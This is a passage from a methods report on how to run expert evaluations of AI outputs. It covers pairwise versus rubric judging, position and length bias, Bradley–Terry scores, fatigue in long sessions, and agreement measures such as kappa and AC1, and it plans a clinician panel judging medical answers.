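Clinicians' choices can also depend on which side of the screen an output appears. Suppose they pick the output on the left 55% of the time when the two are equally good. A new version that always appeared on the left would then win 55% of comparisons against an equally good rival. If it appears on the left half the time, this advantage cancels out of the win rate, although it still distorts some individual choices. Each clinician should therefore see the new version on the left in 30 of 60 comparisons, in random order. The team can then measure the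 bias by comparing the new version's win rate on each side. There is little evidence on how strong this effect is among specialists, but randomising takes almost no effort.

### Ties and pairs that are both unacceptable

A form that offers only A or B is quick, and it can bring out slight preferences that graders would otherwise record as ties. But it also forces graders to pick a winner when there is no real difference, as one of the clinicians in Shah and colleagues' study complained. Allowing ties avoids this, but tired graders may choose a tie to avoid reading closely. Wording the tie option as "no difference that would matter to the patient" can help, because it sets a clearer test than "about the same".

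The team should report ties separately from wins. Suppose the new version wins on 36 of 100 prompts, loses on 24 and ties on 40. Splitting the ties evenly gives it 56%. Counting "wins or ties" gives it 76%, which can make its lead look larger than it is, because the old version scores 64% on the same measure.

Neither a forced choice nor a tie shows that both outputs are dangerous. In the warfarin example, outputs A and B both tell the family that no early blood test is needed. A clinician who has to choose will pick A, and the data will record a win for advice that could lead to a serious bleed. A developer who trained a model on that pair might teach it to list the signs of bleeding and to delay the blood test until next month.

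It is better to keep the choice and also ask about each output, "Could this go to the patient as it stands?" These answers are absolute ratings, and they should take little extra time once the clinician has read both outputs. A "both unacceptable" button would also catch this pair, but it would miss pairs in which only one output is dangerous. If it replaced the choice, the clinician could no longer record that A is less bad than B.

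OpenAI needed a further round of grading to get similar information. Other specialists looked at tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and rated how serious the failure was. They chose "acceptable but subpar" in about half of the ratings and judged the model's work better than the professional's in 23%. They judged the work unfit for use in roughly 26% and catastrophic in 3%, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. A win rate counts all of these as the same loss. This round covered only losses, so it missed any dangerous work that had beaten or tied with a poor human deliverable.

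### Strength, reasons and repeats

If experts are asked how much better the chosen output is, developers can distinguish narrow wins from decisive ones and give the narrow ones less weight in training. But one clinician's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and the same problem makes absolute scores hard to compare between people. A scale with three levels is probably enough. Experts still need to be asked whether each output is acceptable, because a clinician may strongly prefer one of two dangerous answers.

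A written reason takes longer but is often more useful. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped their graders' explanations by theme. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not fully follow instructions. The researchers then prompted GPT-5 to check its work and layout thoroughly and avoid unnecessary words, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

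One sentence from each clinician naming the difference that decided the choice should be enough. "A lists the signs of bleeding" gives the team a possible rubric item. "A sounds more caring" is also useful because it shows that tone is influencing the votes. The reasons aren't fully reliable, since a clinician who preferred an answer for its tone may still cite a medical detail.

Repeating some pairs shows how consistent each clinician is. In the plan, 60 of the 360 comparisons are repeats, ten per clinician. The repeats should come on a later day, with the sides swapped, and include both close pairs and pairs where one output is clearly better. If a clinician reverses three choices out of ten, those pairs may have been nearly equal, or the clinician may have read carelessly. If the clinician picked the left-hand output both times, position is a likely explanation. Ten repeats are too few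 to rank the clinicians by reliability, but all 60 together show roughly how much of the panel's disagreement could come from clinicians being inconsistent in their own choices.

### Turning votes into scores

The usual way to combine votes on many pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It is the formula by which reward models turn the gap between two outputs' scores, rA and rB, into the probability that an expert will prefer A:

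P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When A and B have equal scores, the probability that A wins is 50%. If A wins a share P of the votes comparing it with B, A's estimated score minus B's is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P).

Suppose that clinicians prefer Output A to Output B in 80% of votes. The gap between the two outputs' scores is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The clinicians also compare A with a new Output C, which calls for an INR test within days, and prefer C in 75% of votes, a gap of about 1.1. If B's score is 0, then A's is 1.4 and C's is 2.5. Although nobody has compared C with B, the model predicts that C would win with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5)), or 92%.

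The choice of 0 for B was arbitrary. As with a reward model's scores, adding a constant k to every score leaves the differences unchanged: (rA + k) − (rB + k) = rA − rB. The table shows the scores before and after subtracting 10. The last column is for a different prompt, on which three safe answers differ only in clarity but happen to receive the same votes as the outputs for the first prompt. We therefore can't tell from the votes which outputs are acceptable.

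| Output | Score | Score minus 10 | Acceptable, warfarin prompt | Acceptable, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.5 | −7.5 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 1.4 | −8.6 | No | Yes |
| B | 0 | −10 | No | Yes |

The line between acceptable and unacceptable falls between C and A on the warfarin prompt and somewhere below B on the other. The scores are identical, so more voting on these pairs would not reveal the difference. The team needs some absolute judgments to place the line, and it gets them by asking whether each output could go to the patient. Including a professional's answer among the competitors gives the scale a familiar reference point but not a safety standard, because the professional may also have made a mistake.

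Under the model, the information one vote gives about the gap is proportional to P × (1 − P). The product is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, 0.19 when one output has a 75% chance of winning, and only 0.01 when it has a 99% chance. A vote on a pair that lopsided gives about one twenty-fifth as much information as a vote on an even one.

There are two practical reasons to prefer pairs with a moderate gap in quality, even though evenly matched pairs are best by this measure. First, if one output is only slightly better and wins 55% of votes, the other 45% are wrong, and a developer with one vote per pair can't tell which votes those are. Second, the model treats the choice between equal outputs as a fair coin toss, but experts who see no difference in substance may choose the longer or more confident answer. Collecting more votes does not average out that error.

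Another difficulty with small panels is that when all three clinicians choose A, P is 100% and the formula gives an infinite gap. Software normally avoids this by pulling the scores towards one another, so the size of the gap depends partly on a setting that someone chose. For the team's main question, it makes more sense to give each version of the assistant a single score based on all the votes. A 65% win rate would correspond to a gap of about 0.6.

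### Length and tone

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features influence comparisons more than they influence absolute scores. The judges were four models from the Llama and Qwen families, not experts. The researchers first recorded which of two responses each judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts or errors, and asked the judge again.

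In direct comparisons, the judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases. When they scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 7, the order changed in only 9%. The three kinds of rewriting had similar effects.

In a separate test, the researchers used responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well but differed in tone or wordiness. When the judges compared two responses only on how well they followed those instructions, they declared a tie in just 2% to 7% of cases, even though the prompt allowed ties. When they scored each response separately, they gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. The researchers also made responses that broke one or two instructions sound more assertive. The judges then became much worse at picking the compliant response in a direct comparison, but their separate scores stayed about as accurate.

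Part of the advantage of absolute scores may come from their coarseness. A judge that gives most decent responses the same score will rarely change their order, but it will also miss small differences that matter. In the test with broken instructions, the better response did receive the higher score when responses were scored separately, which partly answers this objection. But formatting instructions are easy to check, and a judge might find it much harder to score the quality of medical advice without a second response for comparison.

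The 35% figure should not be applied to doctors or lawyers, who may be less swayed by a confident tone than these models, two of which were very small. But Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people are also drawn to assertive writing. Yang and colleagues observe that graders can agree because they all respond to the same surface features, so agreement between experts would not rule out this bias.

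The study also found choices that the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. The smaller of two Llama 3 models preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of cases, and the larger did so in 7.6%. When the judges ranked three responses at once, replacing one of them reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the order of presentation. A team whose experts rank several outputs at once, as InstructGPT's contractors and GDPval's graders did, should also show them some of the pairs separately, to check whether their preferences stay the same.

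Style is sometimes a legitimate reason to prefer one output over another. The layout of a slide deck is part of its quality, and a frightened family may need a calm tone. The clinicians should agree beforehand on what counts. If the purpose is to find the safer version, their instructions should be to consider tone only where it affects whether the family will understand and act on the advice.

To check whether length affects the votes, the team can compare the new version's win rate on prompts where its output is longer with its win rate on the rest. A large difference would suggest a bias toward length but not prove it, because longer answers often contain more useful information. For a cleaner test, the team can follow Tripathi and colleagues' method by padding ten outputs with sentences that add nothing and having clinicians compare the padded copies with the originals. If the clinicians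 usually prefer the padded copies, the team should give both versions of the assistant the same word limit before collecting the remaining votes.

### GDPval results in 2026

The win rates in the GDPval paper are now out of date. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the professional's deliverable in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures combine wins and ties, so they do not show how often graders preferred the model's work.

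When scores are this high, comparing models with a fixed human deliverable starts to become less useful for distinguishing the leading ones. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this and suggested replacing the human baseline with stronger models over time. The testing company Artificial Analysis now compares models with one another on the same 220 tasks. According to its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, the company converts the results of blind comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

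In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) listed ratings of 1,759.6 for Claude Fable 5, 1,747.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,493.7 for GPT-5.5. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would beat Sol about 52% of the time, and Sol would beat GPT-5.5 about 81% of the time. Without the human deliverable as a reference point, an employer cannot tell from a rating of 1,748 whether the work is good enough to use.

Neither that page nor OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page from September, gives a newer win rate against professionals. Recent GDPval figures may not reflect the opinion of experts, because OpenAI also offers an automated grader for the tasks. In 2025 the grader agreed with specialists 66% of the time, and less often on the work of OpenAI's stronger models.

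OpenAI still uses GDPval for research. Its *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published in December, examines whether improvements on the benchmark correlate with growth in business use. Departments tended to increase their use of OpenAI's most advanced models faster when GPT-5.6 had improved more on their kind of work. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

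## Accuracy, speed and fatigue when protocols are tried on the same work

GDPval uses a single protocol to measure how well models work. To learn whether one protocol gives better judgments than another, researchers have to try both on the same outputs and have some idea beforehand of which outputs are better. Yang and colleagues did this in JudgmentBench, where lawyers judged legal work by comparison and by rubric.

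### Lawyers comparing and scoring the same work

The 30 tasks come from a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey built to resemble work at large US firms. One task is to draft an indemnification clause that favours the client, and another is to write questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

The researchers produced the three levels of quality by giving Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that listed six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, and set all of them to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". For each task, the model wrote 50 versions at each level, so the results would not depend on one unusually good or bad draft. The researchers deliberately kept the differences modest. GPT-5.4 picked the excellent version over the good one 69% of the time. Some other ways of varying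 quality raised that figure to as much as 90%, but would have made the comparisons too easy.

Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, alternated between the two protocols from task to task. On one task, a lawyer scored three outputs, one from each level, against the rubric. On the next, the lawyer compared three outputs in pairs and could not declare a tie. No lawyer did the same task both ways, so a lawyer's rubric scores could not influence their comparisons of the same documents.

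The lawyers chose the output from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. When they used the rubrics, the higher-level output got the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers also pooled all the judgments on each task to rank the three levels. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the intended order and 0 is no relationship, the rankings averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores.

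### Why pooling widens the gap

Both pairs of figures describe the same judgments, but the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 looks much larger than the gap between 66.9% and 54.2% because the first pair combines many votes. Each pair of levels received an average of 17 comparisons per task. If votes are independent and each has a 66.9% chance of being right, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. With a 54.2% chance, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time.

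The pooled results roughly follow this pattern. Comparisons ranked the good level above the intermediate one on 93% of tasks and the excellent level above the good one on 83%, while rubric scores did so on 60% and 53%. The correlation also exaggerates small errors because there are only three levels to rank, so swapping two adjacent levels cuts it from 1 to 0.5.

More scoring would not necessarily improve the rubric results. Yang and colleagues explain that adding lawyers brings the comparisons closer to what lawyers generally prefer, but brings the rubric scores closer to whatever the rubric gives points for. If a rubric has no points for nuance, its scores will miss nuance however many lawyers apply it correctly. On individual criteria, outputs from different levels received the same points about three quarters of the time. In the five rubrics the researchers examined, 80% of the items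 matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of those items concerned completeness. Different rubrics might have done better.

A small panel benefits much less from pooling. With three votes per prompt, as the clinicians plan, judges as accurate as these lawyers would reach the right majority on about 74% of prompts by comparison and 56% by rubric. The 66.9% is therefore a better basis for the team's planning than the 0.908, which a much larger panel might achieve.

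### How much of the advantage depends on length

In 99.3% of the pairs, the output from the higher quality level also had more words, and excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer document would have been more accurate than the lawyers by 32 percentage points.

To see how much length mattered, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept each excellent output but had the model rewrite the weaker one at the same quality setting, making it longer than the excellent output by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, a 600-word output paired with a 1,000-word excellent one was rewritten to about 1,400 words. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs, but they chose it in only 43.7% after the lengths were reversed.

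A simple model splits the original advantage into a part that goes with length (L) and a part that goes with everything else (Q), both in percentage points. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length is associated with about two thirds of the 20.3 points by which the lawyers originally beat chance. If the outputs were equally long, the model predicts that the lawyers would choose the excellent one 57% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, and the share of the 20.3 points left for other differences could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

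Not all of the length effect is bias. A longer memo may cover an exception the client needs to know about, and rewriting a weak draft at greater length may have improved it. But 57% is uncomfortably close to the 54.2% achieved with the rubrics. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different sets of pairs and nobody scored the lengthened documents by rubric. Those documents might also score higher on a rubric that mostly rewards completeness.

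The intended order, which the prompts set, is also open to some doubt. The seven lawyers with 20 or more years' experience agreed with it in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for the 14 lawyers with four to seven years. These groups are small, but lawyers seem unlikely to get worse at recognising good work as they gain experience. Senior lawyers may want something different from what the prompt called excellent, such as a shorter memo. Real documents also tend to be strong in some ways and weak in others, whereas all six qualities here rose and fell together.

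JudgmentBench is good evidence that quick comparisons can pick up differences that a particular set of rubrics misses. It provides no evidence on whether comparisons work better than reference answers, because the study included none. Yang and colleagues note that developers often assume rubrics made from reference answers are about as informative as rubrics written by experts. They consider this an open question in professions where experts dispute what the reference answer should be.

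### Ranking systems and judging single reports

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, examined what a team can learn from an overall preference. AI systems wrote long reports with citations to answer computer science questions, and a judge model scored the reports for coverage, relevance and two aspects of citation quality. The researchers wanted to know how well these scores matched experts' preferences.

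Five experts, four of them with doctorates, ranked reports in sets of three by awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The sets covered 200 questions, and two experts ranked each set. The two gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. In many of the other pairs, one expert called a tie and the other did not. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9% if those cases count as half an agreement, but half credit for every disputed pair would only raise it to 77.5%. They may have counted those cases as full agreement.

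The table shows how closely the judge model's scores matched the experts' rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

| What the judge and experts ranked | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Five systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Individual reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

A value of 0.40 means that the judge and the experts put about 70% of the possible pairs of systems in the same order. Hwang and colleagues conclude that preference rankings are suitable for comparing whole systems but not for assessing single reports. The conclusion about whole systems depends heavily on the second row of the table, which leaves out Elicit, a research tool. Experts liked Elicit's reports less than the judge did, and the researchers suspect that their own reformatting had harmed those reports. They may be right, but leaving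 out the system that caused the most disagreement was bound to improve the match. The comparison is also small, since five systems form only ten pairs.

The numbers also measure agreement with a judge model, not with a known order like the one in JudgmentBench. A low value could mean that the judge was wrong, the experts were inconsistent, or the judge and the experts used different criteria. A better general reason to trust preferences more for systems than for single reports is that careless or idiosyncratic votes tend to cancel out over 200 questions but can decide the result on any one of them.

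There is stronger evidence that an overall preference reveals little about specific qualities. The judge's relevance scores matched the experts' preferences on only 34.5% of pairs, about what guessing would give if wins, losses and ties were equally common. In a follow-up with 60 pairs, experts also rated each quality directly. The judge's coverage scores matched the experts' overall preferences on 25.0% of those pairs, but matched their coverage ratings on 58.3%. If the clinicians want to know whether an automatic safety score works, they have to rate safety itself, because their votes for the better answer could make the score look better or worse than it is.

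The judge's overall scores also matched the experts' preferences less often when the experts wrote questions about their own research (57.3% of 75 pairs) than when they chose existing questions close to their field (65.0% of 60 pairs). With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that the judge model may imitate a generally competent reader better than someone who knows the literature in detail.

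### What schools have learned about comparisons

Education researchers have for years assessed pupils' work by comparing pieces, a method they call comparative judgment. *Comparative judgement in education research* gives the example of a teacher deciding which of two pieces of writing is better. Several assessors make many such decisions, and the Bradley–Terry model turns them into a score for each piece.

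Two studies of comparative judgement give a rough idea of how many comparisons a reliable ranking needs. Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the pieces rather than noise. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) covers 49 assessments and finds that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), which draws on 101 sets of data, finds that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough, but recommends aiming for a reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

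The clinicians' plan compares each output with the same rival only three times before the repeats, which is far too few comparisons to rank the 200 outputs individually. Ten comparisons per output would require 1,000 in total, since each comparison counts for two outputs, and would take about 167 hours. It would also require comparisons that mean little, such as whether a reply about warfarin is better than a reply about a rash. The plan doesn't need to rank individual outputs because it combines the votes on all 100 prompts to compare just two versions of the assistant.

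### How long each judgment takes

A single comparison is usually quick, but the number of pairs can grow fast. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany tried six methods on the same eight short texts from four models. Twenty people took part, none recruited for professional expertise. Five people used each of the four scoring methods. The other two methods were written and spoken feedback, which everyone could give.

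People who rated eight texts separately took 26 minutes on average, while those who compared every text with every other took 61 minutes. Each comparison took about 2.2 minutes and each rating about 3.3, but eight texts make 28 pairs, and twenty would make 190. A team with many versions to test can compare a sample of the pairs. A team with only two versions has one pair per prompt, so it doesn't need to sample.

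GPT-4 ranked first under all four scoring methods, but some other models' ranks varied by method. With five people per method, those differences could easily be due to chance. The participants' comments are more useful than the rankings. Three of the five who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some started skimming because the texts were repetitive.

A third source of timings is *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories. The table lists its timing beside the others.

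| Study | Judgment | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Compare two legal documents | 1.9 minutes |
| Yang and colleagues | Score one legal document by rubric | 4.7 minutes |
| Popp and colleagues | Compare two short texts on ten criteria | 2.2 minutes |
| Popp and colleagues | Rate one short text on ten criteria | 3.3 minutes |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Compare two stories | 5.2 minutes |
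| Hwang and colleagues | Rank three long reports | 45–50 minutes |
| Hwang and colleagues | Rank three long reports and rate specific qualities | 90 minutes |

The material seems to affect judging time at least as much as the protocol does. GDPval's comparisons of professional work took over an hour each. Time also varied among the seven story readers, from a median of under two minutes per pair for the fastest to about seven for the slowest. The researchers kept the fastest reader's answers because that person read professionally and worked at a steady pace, and because leaving them out barely changed the results.

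The lawyers' 1.9 minutes should not be a target for medical work. At an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute, a person can read about 480 words in that time, yet in half of the pairs the two documents differed in length by more than about 600 words. Even allowing for documents they had already read, many of the lawyers must have skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have been fast partly because they took shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document. Comparisons matched the intended order 64.9% of the time in the quicker half of the evaluations and 70.8% of the time in the slower half.

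None of these studies timed experts as they wrote reference answers. GDPval's self-reported 404 minutes per task covers whole pieces of work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, so the assumption of 30 minutes per medical answer needs testing. Each clinician could first write two answers and make three comparisons, which would take about nine of the panel's 60 hours. The team can keep these results if it doesn't change the instructions afterwards.

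None of the studies had the same experts both write reference answers and choose between outputs on the same prompts to see which method worked better. InstructGPT's contractors did both kinds of work, but they were not specialists, and the researchers were not comparing the two tasks. Shah and colleagues' clinicians wrote rubrics instead of answers, and JudgmentBench's lawyers wrote neither rubrics nor answers. Any claim that either method is more accurate than the other therefore has to combine studies of different people doing different work.

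### What long sessions do to experts

Research on fatigue does not point to a fixed limit on how long one clinician can judge, though ten hours is a lot. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed 360 experts in England's breast screening programme as they read mammograms from more than a million women. After 200 mammograms without a break of at least 20 minutes, the experts were just as good at detecting cancer as they were at the start. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

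Laboratory results are less reassuring. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six earlier experiments. The share of abnormal cases that readers caught fell by eight percentage points over a session of 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 CT scans. It hardly changed over 60 bone X-rays and rose by 15 points over 27 mammograms.

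The steep fall may be partly because the CT scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, so tired readers could not slow down. In the screening programme, the experts chose their own pace and breaks, and a real woman's health depended on each decision. The six clinicians would also be free to set their own pace, but if the patients are invented and the pay is per item, they may care less about each decision than they would in a clinic.

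Very long days seem to reduce accuracy. The review *Fatigue in radiology* cites a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. In the last two hours, 2% of their reports had a major discrepancy with the final interpretation, compared with 1% earlier.

Marking is closer to what the clinicians would do. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, compared shift and session lengths for 72 people scoring recordings from an English speaking test. Those with shorter shifts or sessions were more accurate and consistent on average, and the best results came from six hours split into three two-hour sessions. Two-hour sessions would suit the clinicians too. Each clinician would do five, with 12 comparisons or four written answers per session.

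Tiredness can also lead to unfair marks when everyone works in the same order. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) studied grading at a large US university where the software listed students alphabetically. Work graded later received lower marks and harsher comments. Students whose surnames began with U to Z lost about 0.6 points out of 100, according to The Hechinger Report. When teachers worked backwards from Z, students at the start of the alphabet got the lower marks instead. Students graded later also complained more about their marks, which suggests that teachers were grading less well and not just spotting more mistakes.

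Scores can change over a session for reasons other than fatigue. In an experiment reported in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 people scored only five items, in different orders. The two weakest items got lower scores when they came late in the series, and the best item tended to get a higher one. Raters probably started cautiously and used more of the scale once they knew what to expect. This is mainly a problem for absolute ratings, since someone making a comparison always has another output in view. A few practice items that cover the full range of quality should reduce it.

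People who label text for AI projects can slip into repeating the same label. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. Their runs of identical labels averaged about 1.4 or 1.5 labels at first and 1.7 to 1.9 by the last batches. The runs grew most consistently for two of the three, and agreement among the annotators fell most steeply in the same late batches. Longer runs alone don't prove inattention, because the later texts could have been different.

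Asking people whether they are tired helps only a little, because someone who is answering without thinking may not notice. Four of the seven story readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their answers and two said "maybe".

There is less evidence about writing. In *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), untrained people described images aloud in ten-minute rounds. By the fourth round, the rate at which they added separate pieces of information had fallen from 0.40 to 0.25 on the researchers' measure. This suggests that people who have to produce content may start leaving things out quite early, although describing a picture is very different from advising a patient.

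### How to spot tiredness in each protocol

A tired clinician writing reference answers will probably write less and skip whatever needs looking up. Copying a paragraph from an earlier answer, or asking a chatbot for one, also becomes more tempting. The team can track how the length of each answer, the time it took and the number of omissions the reviewer found change over a session. It should also search for passages repeated across one clinician's answers. Omissions are the most useful sign, because a shorter answer may just mean that the clinician has become more concise, much as the mammogram readers became faster without missing more cancers.

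Tiredness is harder to see in comparisons, because a careless click looks the same as a considered one. Tired clinicians are likely to rely on things they can see without reading closely, such as length, layout and position. The team can check whether clinicians choose the longer output, or the one on the left, more often at the end of a session than at the start. If the new version of the assistant tends to write longer answers, votes from tired clinicians could raise its win rate, so the team should calculate the win rate separately for early and late votes.

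Long runs of choices on one side are another warning sign. If outputs are randomly assigned to sides and a clinician favors neither side, there is about a 5% chance of a run of ten lefts or ten rights somewhere in 60 comparisons. With six clinicians, there is about a 27% chance that at least one has such a run. A single run is therefore a reason to check that clinician's timings and written reasons, but not to discard the votes.

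Each clinician should see the prompts in a different random order. They will still get tired, but this keeps the same prompts from always coming last, as the students at the end of the alphabet did. It also helps the team tell whether poor judgments come from fatigue or from difficult prompts, which it couldn't do if all six clinicians reached the hardest prompts at the end.

The team can also use the 60 repeated comparisons to check for fatigue by repeating pairs on which all three clinicians originally agreed, 30 near the start of sessions and 30 near the end. If clinicians depart from the agreed choice in three early repeats and nine late ones, fatigue is a likely explanation, but with so few repeats the difference could be chance.

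Repeating a reference answer would take another half hour, but the plan already has two clinicians answering 20 of the prompts. The team can schedule each pair of answers so that one clinician writes near the start of a session and the other near the end, with each clinician getting as many early slots as late ones. A reviewer who doesn't know which answer came late then counts the omissions in both.

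## Measuring and handling disagreement between experts

Even rested clinicians who read every word will disagree about some outputs. The team needs to know how much the clinicians disagree, and whether the cause is mistakes or different ideas of good care. The usual statistics measure only the amount of disagreement, and they can give very different impressions of the same votes.

### Four measures and one table of votes

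Suppose two clinicians each look at 100 outputs and answer yes or no to the question "Could this go to the patient as it stands?" The table shows invented results for two sets of outputs, one evenly mixed and one mostly good.

| | Evenly mixed set | Mostly good set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first clinician says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second clinician says yes | 5 | 5 |
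| Both say no | 45 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| ICC | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the two clinicians gave the same verdict. It does not correct for agreement by chance. In the mostly good set, each clinician says yes to 90% of outputs. If they did that at random, without reading the outputs, they would both say yes to 81% and both say no to 1%, so they would agree on 82%.

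Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

In the evenly mixed set, chance agreement is only 50%, so the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

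Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing votes, and on a rating scale it can treat a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one. By convention, 0.80 or more indicates strong agreement, and values from about 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest, here the real differences between outputs, divided by the total variance. For yes-or-no votes, it is close to kappa and alpha. If one clinician gives four outputs 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a stricter colleague gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, they never agree on a score but put the outputs in the same order. The "consistency" version of the ICC ignores the difference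 in strictness and gives 1, while the "absolute agreement" version counts it and gives 0.77. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when raters differ in this way.

The ICC also depends on which outputs the raters see. If the outputs are all about equally good, even small differences between raters can produce a low value.

### Why the same votes can look good or poor

AC1, in the last row of the table, is the statistician Kilem Gwet's alternative to kappa. It uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no votes, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of yes votes. This estimate falls as the votes become more lopsided, to 0.18 in the mostly good set, so AC1 stays high where kappa drops.

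Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that researchers could always use AC1. In their study, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. The evaluators agreed on 84.2% of trials and their AC1 was 0.881, but their kappa was only 0.042. Zec and colleagues consider the kappa misleading, but their own counts suggest otherwise. The evaluators agreed that most trials had randomised individuals, but they hardly agreed at all on which ones had not. One evaluator never used the label "community", and the other two used it ten times between them but, as far as the totals show, on the same trial only once.

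AC1 can greatly overstate agreement. Two clinicians who each clicked yes at random 90% of the time would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78.

*Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of templates for medical referrals, shows how much the choice of agreement measure matters. Models listed the information a specialist needs from a referring doctor. Another model matched the items on each list with those in an expert's template, and three physicians rated each match as full, partial or wrong. The physicians' exact agreement was 86.9% and their AC1 was 0.904, which both look excellent, but their alpha was 0.612, which is too low even for tentative conclusions. They rated 94.1% of the matches as full, so much of their agreement could have come from choosing the most common answer. The results are good evidence that the matching usually worked, but much weaker evidence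 that physicians can agree on which matches were faulty.

Votes that lean heavily towards failure have the same effect. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed on 84.1% of judgments on average, with a kappa of 0.612. Raw agreement and kappa differed most for two small models that got only 13.6% and 16.6% of answers right.

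However, lopsided votes don't explain every low kappa. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians agreed on 74% of cases, with a kappa of 0.47. Those two numbers imply a chance agreement of about 51%, which means the votes were close to evenly split, although the paper attributes the low kappa partly to lopsided votes. Kappa was low because the clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the cases, and AC1 was hardly higher, at 0.50.

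Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advise researchers to consider reporting at least two measures and warn against comparing kappas between studies. Publishing the counts is even more useful. Of the 15 outputs in the mostly good set that at least one clinician rejected, both rejected only five. None of the summary figures shows this, and anyone relying on the panel to catch dangerous answers needs to know it.

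### From agreement to accuracy

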